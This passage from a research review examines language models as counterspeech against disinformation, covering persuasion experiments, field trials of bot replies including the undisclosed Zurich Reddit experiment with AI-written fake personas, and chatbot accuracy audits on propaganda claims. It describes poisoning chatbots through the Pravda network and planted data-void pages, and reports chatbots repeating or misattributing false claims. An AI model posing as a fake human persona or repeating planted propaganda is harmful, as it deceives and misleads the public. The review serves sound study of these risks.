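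An explicit accusation of bias reduces a model's persuasiveness more. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested GPT-4.1's attempts to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party and details of his political donations or statements.

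Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, which is 28% less, and the share of people who gave up the misconception entirely dropped from 34% to 22%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that the model was on the other side. They wrote more and argued back more rather than ignoring the model.

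The researchers used only true information about Altman, and this was enough to portray him as an ally of either party. An influence operation could do the same to the owner of almost any large AI company, without answering any of the model's corrections. The model would still persuade people, though less. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warning also made participants less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

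Telling people that the model is trying to persuade them may also make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, this disclosure made no clear difference, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that it reduced persuasion. Labelled messages will probably work somewhat less well than unlabelled ones in some settings.

### Conversational style

A conversational style can increase trust in a false answer. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant, which gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant's style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that this style makes people less likely to think of the assistant as a machine that lacks human judgment.

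The researchers also tested ways to make people more careful. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that an icon warning that the answer might be wrong did not lower trust on its own. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, which nearly half did when they had the choice. Those people may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the button may have had less effect than the result suggests. Still, a small disclaimer under a chatbot's answer probably does little to protect people from its mistakes.

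A counterspeech system's results will therefore depend on its instructions, its accuracy and whose side people think it is on. A developer can change the instructions at any time, accuracy will be worst when a story is new, and critics can change what people think of the model's owner. An effect measured in one experiment may not hold if any of these changes.

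## Field experiments with unsolicited messages: adverts and bot replies

Adverts and bot replies reach people who are busy with something else, unlike the paid participants in a laboratory experiment. Researchers have tested both on real platforms, and most of the effects they measured are far smaller than those in the laboratory.

### Adverts on YouTube

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* includes the best-known trial of prebunking videos as adverts. The researchers showed about 5.4 million American YouTube users a video warning about either emotional language or false dichotomies, which present two options as the only ones. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds, and YouTube offered a random 30% of them a single question within a day. In one version, viewers had to identify the technique used in the claim that caffeine either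 keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing. A matched group of users who had not seen the adverts got the same questions.

Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than the matched group, based on 22,632 answers. This was just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The same two videos had produced effects of d = 0.49 and d = 0.68 in the laboratory, compared with a combined effect of 0.09 on YouTube, on a roughly comparable scale. But the adverts cost only about five cents per view, so even a small effect could be worth the money.

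Google, Jigsaw and Moonshot ran a much larger campaign around the European elections of June 2024, using the videos that Biddlestone and colleagues later tested in their surveys. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* reports that the campaign reached over 120 million people on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and that at least 1.5 million viewers became better at recognising manipulation.

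Moonshot estimated the figure of 1.5 million people from a survey. It asked 304,565 people on YouTube one question each and found that viewers' average score was 1.53 points higher than non-viewers'. It then multiplied each video's gain by the number of people the video had reached. This assumes that people on Facebook and Instagram, whom the survey did not cover, benefited as much as those on YouTube. Moonshot's listed audiences for the separate videos add up to about 124 million, so it may have counted people three times if they saw all three videos. The video about discrediting opponents had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the one about scapegoating had none in Poland.

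To compare the campaign with the laboratory results, Moonshot divided the laboratory effects by six, a ratio from earlier research, and got 1.61 points, close to the 1.53 it had measured. If the same ratio applied to debates with a model, the 12-point fall in conspiracy belief from the second 2024 experiment would shrink to two points outside the laboratory. That is only a guess, because the ratio comes from short videos and other light interventions.

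### The Instagram trial

A later trial on Instagram had a much stronger result. In February 2025 van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second video about fearmongering to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video used an invented headline linking yoga to cancer as its example. One to ten days later, the researchers polled users on whether another invented headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of those who had watched the video, 60% answered correctly, compared with 38% of the control group, a gain of 21 percentage points.

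That figure comes from 806 poll answers, half of them from a control group that never saw the video. The other 403 came from just 0.11% of the 375,597 people the video reached. The researchers had offered the poll only to the 45,285 who watched at least half of the video. If the video helped all 45,285 by 21 points and did nothing for the rest, the average gain among everyone it reached would be 2.6 points, which is in the same range as the gains on YouTube.

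Even that may be too generous, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Instagram does not let advertisers assign people at random, so the researchers put users born in April, July or October in the control group. Birth month is a sensible substitute for random assignment. But the treatment group was then limited to people who had chosen to watch half of an advert about manipulation, while the control group was not filtered in this way. The treatment group answered the poll at more than twice the control group's rate.

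At the follow-up five months later, the gap was still 22 points, although the effect of an earlier video on the same subject had decayed within 48 hours. The effect of 19 seconds of video should fade, so the lasting gap again raises the suspicion that the two groups contained different kinds of people. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a short message about one technique is easier to remember, but they acknowledge that the users who answered the follow-up may have been more motivated.

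A correct answer to this poll also does not show that someone would resist an influence operation. The poll included no honest headline, so someone who had only learned to suspect fearmongering everywhere would have passed. Fewer than half of the control group answered correctly, which suggests that the headline was hard to classify without the hint in the video. The researchers describe recognition as only a first step, and they did not measure whether anyone believed the headline or would have shared it.

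People targeted by a real operation don't see a poll that reveals a trick is present and offers two names for it. A warning about fearmongering would not have helped with the rooftop pictures from Kyiv, which contained no frightening language, or with the school event in Peru, which had really happened.

Google has an interest in these results because it hosts false videos and has reason to favour a remedy that trains viewers and leaves its recommendation system alone. Jigsaw, which is part of Google, paid for the Instagram trial and helped to design the YouTube videos, and one of its staff co-wrote the YouTube study. This does not make the findings wrong. The YouTube study reported missing its own threshold, and another study co-written by a Google employee found no effect.

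### What adverts do to sharing

*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) measured what people posted rather than what they could recognise. The researchers aimed either the video about emotional language or an unrelated one at 967,640 X users who followed accounts with posts flagged as misleading. They found no meaningful difference between the two groups in the emotions in their posts or the reliability of the news sites they linked to. In the pilot, about 0.47% of the links in both groups led to unreliable sites.

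We cannot conclude from the trial that the video failed, however. For privacy reasons, X delivered adverts to only a random part of any list of users, and many of those selected never saw the video. The researchers estimate that about 7.5% of the people they were tracking were exposed, which would have diluted any effect about thirteenfold. They also compared posts from just before and just after the campaign began. The results changed with the length of the period they chose, and some significant effects pointed in opposite directions, so somebody could easily have reported a success by choosing a favourable period.

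Better evidence on sharing comes from adverts that only remind people to think about accuracy. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two randomised trials, one by a team at Meta and one by academics. The Facebook trial involved 33 million users. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw an average of three reminders each in place of ordinary adverts.

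Among Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first reminder reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6% in relative terms, from roughly 219 to 213 in every 10,000 users. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks. The reminders did not significantly reduce the sharing of other posts. On Twitter, 75,763 users took part, and those in the treatment group received about three reminders a day for at least eight days. Among active users who had recently shared poor sources, the chance of sharing them again fell by 3.7% to 6.3%.

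These effects are small but real, about the same size as those of most online advertising, and they lasted only while someone kept paying for reminders. For a model developer, the trials are better evidence about the channel than about the model, since the adverts did not need a language model. A model could write thousands of versions of a video script but could not make people watch the videos.

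### Replies to hateful posts

Unlike an advert, a reply can address what a particular person has just written. But most field experiments with replies concern hate speech rather than false claims. Replying to hate speech means asking someone to behave better, which has little to do with the evidence that models used to persuade people in the laboratory.

In a trial published in 2021, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues sent prewritten replies to some of 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages, and followed all of them for four weeks. Replies that appealed to empathy for the people under attack increased deletions of the original post by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced later xenophobic posts by 0.1 standard deviations. Humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* describes the second result as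 about one-third fewer racist or xenophobic posts. The two figures can both be right because users differ so much in how often they post such messages that a one-third drop is small relative to that variation.

Several of the same researchers ran a follow-up on 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, found that 8.7% of users deleted their tweet after a reply that asked them to see things from the other side, compared with 5.1% of those who got no reply. The replies did not significantly change users' later behaviour. They drew 418 answers, of which 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account that had replied.

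Replies written by a model did worse. In the summer of 2024, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel ran a preregistered experiment on X users who had posted hateful messages (*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, 2024). They randomly divided the users into five groups. One group got no reply. Two got prewritten replies, one appealing to empathy and the other warning that such posts could damage the user's reputation. For the other two groups, Meta's model Llama 3 wrote an appeal or a warning tailored to the post. Each user received at most one reply, and the researchers tracked 2,664 of them for two weeks.

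| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of the user's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Prewritten appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Prewritten warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjusting for differences between users, Bär and colleagues found that the prewritten warning led to about one fewer hateful post per user (p = 0.022). No tailored reply significantly improved any of the three outcomes. The tailored appeal to empathy made users 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than if nobody had replied. Compared with the prewritten versions, users also posted more hate after the tailored warning and used more toxic language after the tailored appeal.

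The evidence that tailoring failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The researchers compared each reply with silence, and each tailored reply with its prewritten counterpart, on three outcomes. About one of these 18 comparisons should look significant by chance. Four did, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. The success of the prewritten warning calls for the same caution, especially since empathy had a consistent effect in Hangartner's experiment and warnings did not. Bär and colleagues suspect the results differ because X had become more hostile between the two experiments.

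They also suggest that a tailored reply might do worse because people may recognise it more easily as the work of a model, and because a single reply gives less room for persuasion than a long conversation. Length is probably the lesser problem, since a single message also worked well in the *Just the Facts* experiments. However, the X users had not given reasons for their views that a model could address.

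Nearly all these outcomes concern the poster. In an influence operation, the poster may be an employee or a program, and so is unlikely to delete a post out of empathy. Whether bystanders stop spreading the post matters more. Gennaro and colleagues examined this by counting likes. Tweets that received a reply asking for a change of perspective got 0.9 likes on average, compared with 2.0 for tweets that received no reply. This result is tentative because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and because the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes.

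### Replies about news and false claims

Real people who believe an operation's story also spread it, and a reply might persuade them to stop. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, corrected 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news to see how this affected what they shared next. A correction might remind people to care about accuracy, or it might make them defensive and shift their attention to how they looked to others.

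The second possibility seems to be what happened. Mosleh told MIT News that corrected users went on to retweet lower-quality, more partisan news, and that their retweets contained more toxic language. A user could accept that one story was false and still react to a public rebuke by sharing something worse, so this is not the backfire effect. The experiment did not use a modern language model, and a politer or better-informed reply might do less damage. But the reply would still be public, unlike the private conversations in which models have done so well.

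A newer experiment, reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), had a more hopeful result. People who received personalised replies from a bot moved further towards the correct answer than a control group did, and more of them said they had changed their minds. But they had signed up for an experiment, so this does not show how strangers would react to a bot replying to their own posts. Field trials of Rand's proposal, in which an openly labelled model corrects false claims unasked, are hard to find.

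The largest trial of model-written replies promoted news rather than correcting false claims. In *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) ran 28 bots on Twitter for two weeks in early 2023. The sample was 28,457 users who tweeted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. GPT-2, a very old model, wrote a remark about the user's tweet, and the software added a link to a reputable news outlet and a suggestion to follow it.

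Users who received replies followed about 0.7 more news accounts than the control group, though the researchers had complete data on this for fewer than half of the sample. Those who received replies from bots with women's names and faces also liked slightly more news posts. All the effects were below 0.1 standard deviations, and the increase in likes appeared only among people who already tweeted about politics. The bots had no detectable effect on how much news or politics people shared. They sent 28,211 replies and received 241 back, fewer than one per hundred. A current model would write better replies, but most of these users apparently did not want to discuss the news with a stranger.

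### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had run an undisclosed experiment there. People on the forum post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over about four months, the researchers used accounts that passed for ordinary members to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models.

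Some of the accounts claimed experiences that made their arguments more persuasive. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers also used a model to guess the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history and adapt the argument accordingly. They reported in a draft paper that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

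That figure is weak evidence for using personas. The researchers did not randomly assign people to hear from a human or a model, and they did not test the same comments with an AI label, which might have done just as well. The forum is also an unusually favourable setting, since its members ask to have their views challenged. But they had asked other people to do this, and the forum's rules required anyone who used AI to say so.

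The moderators objected that nobody had consented, and that the accounts had used invented identities to manipulate people on painful subjects. They also complained that the researchers had moved to personalised arguments without returning to the university's ethics committee. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that the public needed to know what malicious users could already do, and that asking for consent would have spoiled the test. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

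### Undisclosed personas

Most of the other researchers also hid who was replying, though they didn't go as far as the Zurich team. Askari and colleagues gave their bots human names and photographs of faces. Gennaro and colleagues used fake accounts under human control. Bär and colleagues created their accounts at least three months in advance and had them post about sunsets and share items from NASA so that they would look natural. The Istanbul company that sold fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters prepared its accounts similarly. Because of this concealment, the trials provide little evidence about how people respond to a reply that openly comes from a machine.

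Bär and colleagues took more care than the Zurich team in other respects. They gave their accounts no stated gender, ethnicity or beliefs, had a person check every reply, informed users afterwards and removed the 15 who objected. They also argued that users had consented by accepting X's terms, under which anyone may reply to a public post. This argument is weak, because accepting replies from other users does not imply consent to join an experiment or to mistake a program for one of those users.

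An invented identity matters more when the argument relies on it. If an account with a made-up name links to photographs of drone wreckage, the reader can judge the photographs without knowing who posted them. But if the account claims to belong to a monk who watched the drone hit the roof, the false identity is the evidence, so the message is disinformation even if Russia did hit the monastery. Using several personas also creates the false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear from malicious swarms.

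The best argument for personas is that they might reach people who would dismiss a machine, though in the laboratory they had at most a modest advantage over labelled models. A government that knew a false rumour was about to provoke a riot might think a few fake accounts were justified to prevent it. But the case for deception in research does not apply to deployment. Researchers can limit how many people they deceive, submit their plans to a committee and tell everyone the truth at the end. An operator who told the truth would lose the accounts, so the deception would have to continue for as long as the programme did.

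Secrecy would also be hard to keep. Platforms look for coordinated accounts whatever their message, and the companies that expose foreign operations would find a friendly one by the same methods. The operators of the original rumour could then truthfully say that fake accounts had been used to contradict them, and readers would have good reason to doubt the next real witness who did so.

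## How accurately models judge false claims

Every form of deployment depends on the model judging claims correctly. To test this, auditors collect claims they know to be false, ask chatbots about them and grade the answers. Their published failure rates range from 5% to more than 50%, largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted the answers differently.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

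In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots against the search engines people might use instead. The test covered 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and a leading one that assumed the event was real ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put the 30 questions, in English, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the web.

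NPR graded each answer on three points: whether it opened with an accurate yes or no or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources anywhere, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer had to do all three to count as a debunk. NPR called answers that did none "complete failures" and those that did one or two "muddled", but counted both as failures. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. NPR checked only the gist of each answer, so a debunk could still contain smaller errors.

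Meta AI gave one of the inadequate answers when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none, but that readers shouldn't have to scroll past so much repeated disinformation to find it.

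When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false narrative at all. A first page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though this rule favors search engines, since one good link was enough even if few users would have clicked it. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 answers, because it showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions.

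Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection is partly right about muddled answers, though the context and links help less if someone reads only the opening lines. The second is probably correct, so the results shouldn't be read as the share of all chatbot answers that are wrong. But the rare questions are the relevant ones here, because an influence operation succeeds by making people curious about a false story.

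NewsGuard also has a commercial interest. It sells data to AI companies, including a product called FAILSafe that supplies debunked claims and tracks the websites that spread them. High failure rates help to sell FAILSafe. Sadeghi (2025), a NewsGuard editor, recommends it in *AI and Data Voids* after describing how badly chatbots perform. NewsGuard grades its other audits itself, but NPR graded the July test, using NewsGuard's fact-checks, and concluded that the chatbots had done "surprisingly well".

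### Why failure rates differ

In August 2026 NewsGuard reported that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. The audit tested seven Chinese and ten Western chatbots on ten false claims, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). Lin and Blachez (2026) explain in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that the gap is mainly due to the Chinese chatbots often declining to answer questions on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the user without a correction but doesn't tell them anything false, so these rates don't show that the Chinese chatbots spread falsehoods twice as often.

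Earlier NewsGuard audits show that measured accuracy depends heavily on how refusals are counted. The first two rows below come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the third comes from a separate NewsGuard audit of five Chinese chatbots. The debunking figures in the first two rows were calculated by subtracting the other two columns from 100%.

| Chatbots tested | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
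|---|---|---|---|
| Ten leading chatbots, August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Ten leading chatbots, August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Five Chinese chatbots, asked in English | 40% | 20% | 40% |

NewsGuard's headline for the first two rows was that the rate of false information had nearly doubled. That is true, but the chatbots also debunked more claims than a year earlier because they had stopped refusing to answer. If refusals count as failures, as they did in the comparison of Chinese and Western chatbots, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether to count them depends on the deployment. A refusal in a private chat is a missed chance to correct a false claim, but a system that posts corrections unasked should stay silent when it is unsure.

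Counting refusals can reverse a ranking of models by accuracy. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, gave older models 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. The small model Llama 3.1 8B was 63% accurate and declined only 10%. If these accuracy figures cover only the claims each model classified, GPT-4o judged about 42% of all the claims correctly and Llama about 56%.

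The wording of the question also affects the results. NewsGuard usually tests each claim with a neutral question, a leading question and a "malign" request, such as an instruction to write an article promoting the claim. A chatbot that carries out the malign request has failed to refuse a propagandist, but has not necessarily misjudged the claim. Some of NewsGuard's published rates include these requests and others don't. Maristany de las Casas (2025) varied the wording in a similar way in *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. He asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and counted how many of their 300 answers cited sources tied to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. These are not error rates, because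 a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, but they do suggest that people who already half believe a story get worse sources when they ask about it.

The choice of claims probably affects the results most. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which the world's press had covered in detail, every chatbot except the Chinese DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. Auditors who choose obscure claims get much higher failure rates. Those who ask everyday questions may find hardly any disinformation but many other errors. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the central false claims on the more sensitive subjects, but they sometimes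 presented outdated rules as current, or gave the rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

A broad definition of error also raises the error rate. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. DW, one of the broadcasters, reported that the chatbots "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". That figure covers any significant problem, including poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 20% of answers contained factual inaccuracies.

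Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major chatbot errors over five months in an analysis published in August. One chatbot, for example, accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. A list like this shows what kinds of mistakes chatbots make but not how often they make them.

A more basic limitation of the NewsGuard audits and the NPR test is that they included only false claims, so they cannot measure how well a chatbot tells true claims from false ones. A chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score.

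### Missing sources or deliberate poisoning?

Chatbots do worst where reliable sources are scarce, but researchers disagree about whether propagandists are deliberately exploiting this. The dispute centres on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

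The following month NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of responses, debunked them in 48% and gave no answer in the rest, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Sadeghi argues that this was the intended result. She quotes John Mark Dougan, an American-born propagandist for the Kremlin, who told a meeting in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". She also describes Russian media reports that a strike on Ukraine had killed "Jepp Hansen", an invented Danish pilot. Hardly anything else online mentioned that name, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

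Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less to worry about. In April 2025 they repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. All the answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda stories. Questions about widely debunked claims produced no such links. They argue that if the network had groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and grading rules, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as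 disinformation.

These criticisms are reasonable, but the 5% is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's 34%. Alyukov and colleagues checked only whether an answer confirmed the false claim, so evasive answers counted in the chatbot's favour. A third of the answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports". The 416 answers also came from only 13 questions, and a different 13 could have given quite different results.

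The two disputed explanations are also closer than they seem. A newer experiment shows that someone can deliberately exploit a data void without flooding the web. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) identified or created 56 data voids, published one page about each and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Material from these pages appeared in 31% of the answers. When a chatbot used or cited the material, it added a warning only 27% of the time. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. The experiment assumed that something had already prompted the user to ask about the planted topic, as an influence operation would do on social media.

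The evidence supports Alyukov and colleagues' view that chatbots rely on bad pages mainly because good sources are scarce. It also supports Sadeghi's view of the danger, because a propagandist can choose a subject that nobody else has written about. There is less evidence that the Pravda network has changed what models learn in training. An audit of a chatbot that searches the web can't easily separate the effects of training from those of the search results.

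The best evidence about the effect of training data concerns ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*, compared models' answers across languages and found them more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The comparison covered 37 countries, according to UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*. It shows only a correlation, so the researchers also studied China in detail and found text from state-coordinated media in models' training data. China's government controls so much of what people publish in Chinese that models absorb its wording without the government needing to aim the material at chatbots.

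### Can developers block the bad sources?

Sadeghi doubts that blocking chatbots from reading propaganda sites is enough, even though her employer sells data for this purpose. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sources. Blocking also misses propaganda on respectable sites. *SWARM* (2026) describes a test on search results in several languages in which 251 documents that supported Russian propaganda narratives came from sites that were not on a list of known propaganda sites. Of these documents, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

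Models that read the documents themselves had some success at identifying propaganda. The best, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of 0.71 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged documents that are propaganda with the share of all propaganda that the model finds. Many of the false alarms were documents that discussed a subject factually without endorsing the Russian view of it. A filter that removed these would make the data void bigger, because articles debunking a story also have to discuss it.

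### Breaking news, images and language

NPR's test was probably easier for chatbots than judging new claims would be, because some of its narratives were already months old and NewsGuard had fact-checked all of them. The test therefore gives little evidence about chatbots' accuracy in the first hours of a story, when a correction would be most valuable. Full Fact found that chatbots repeated misinformation both before and after it published an article on the subject, though some later corrected themselves. A fact-check helps only if the chatbot finds it and uses it properly. A model can also treat outdated knowledge as current, which is one explanation for Gemini's denials that Charlie Kirk had been murdered.

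Images cause a different problem because the falsehood is often in the caption. A post can present a genuine video of one explosion as footage of another, and an image search may return other posts with the same wrong caption. For Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), staff searched Google Lens with screenshots from misleading videos they had already fact-checked, including some supposedly from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Google's AI summaries failed to recognise at least ten of them as misleading.

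The language of the question affects which sources the search finds. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims. Its main figures count only answers to neutral and leading questions. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of these answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said it had found no credible evidence of this. When asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

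The subject of a claim affected chatbots' accuracy more than the language did. Chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers about Taiwan and 20% of answers about the West, probably because few international outlets cover Taiwanese local politics. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. The audit lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0 among the products tested, but newer versions of both had been available for some time, so these figures may not describe current chatbots.

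Maristany de las Casas found that language hardly affected how often chatbots cited Russian state sources, but he compared only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all of which have large independent presses. Smaller languages may be more vulnerable. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. A developer that tests its counterspeech only in English may therefore miss some of its worst failures.

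A model can add claims that its sources do not contain, even when those sources are good. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

### Giving models better evidence

If poor sources cause most of the errors, supplying good ones should fix them. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 models and more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked information. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each rating and averaged the six.

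Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 without outside evidence. Versions that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a source. Giving the models the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90.

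The low scores understate how well the models would do in practice, because calling a "False" claim "Mostly False" counts as an error. The high scores are inflated because the database included PolitiFact's article on the claim being judged, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the model was given six summaries, the matching one was among them 98% of the time, so the model mostly had to recognise the claim and copy the rating. This shows that a model can reliably pass on a verdict people have already reached, which would be useful when an operation recycles an old story, but not that it can judge a new one. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news, and all the models they tested are now old.

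Someone also has to choose the curated evidence, and users may not trust the choice. The sources GPT-4o cited were highly reliable by NewsGuard's ratings but leaned left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. This lean may reflect which outlets publish fact-checks rather than bias in the model. Either way, an influence operation could use it to portray the model as partisan, which makes corrections less persuasive.

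### Judging the poster instead of the claim

A model that checks posts can often see who wrote them. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested whether information about the author affects a model's verdict. They attached PolitiFact claims to invented accounts that differed only in the owner's job, such as line cook or accountant. They compared versions of the same models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

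Post-training made models more likely to judge a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job, but only when it followed an openly published recipe called Tülu-3. Models that Meta, Alibaba and Mistral had trained with their own methods did not change in this way. Before post-training, OLMo-2 32B, one of the affected models, was slightly more likely to judge a claim true when the poster was a line cook. Afterwards, a lower-status job pushed it slightly towards "false". Post-training did not make the model any better at detecting the poster's job, which its internal states already revealed almost perfectly.

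The effect was less than one percentage point, and none of seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google doubted people with lower-status jobs more, so the result gives no reason to think that today's chatbots discriminate by class. But it shows that a routine change in training can unintentionally alter whom a model believes, so a developer would need to repeat such tests for each new version. Hiding the poster's account from the model would remove the risk, but it would also remove some useful evidence. For example, all seven commercial models doubted a poster more if two of their earlier posts had been rated false, which is often sensible.

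The same study contains one of the few recent measurements of how often models reject true claims. Without web search or any information about the poster, two of the smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, called 68% to 70% of the true claims false. Both would have scored very well in an audit that contained only false claims. Larger models and models with search should reject fewer true claims.

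### False alarms among a million posts

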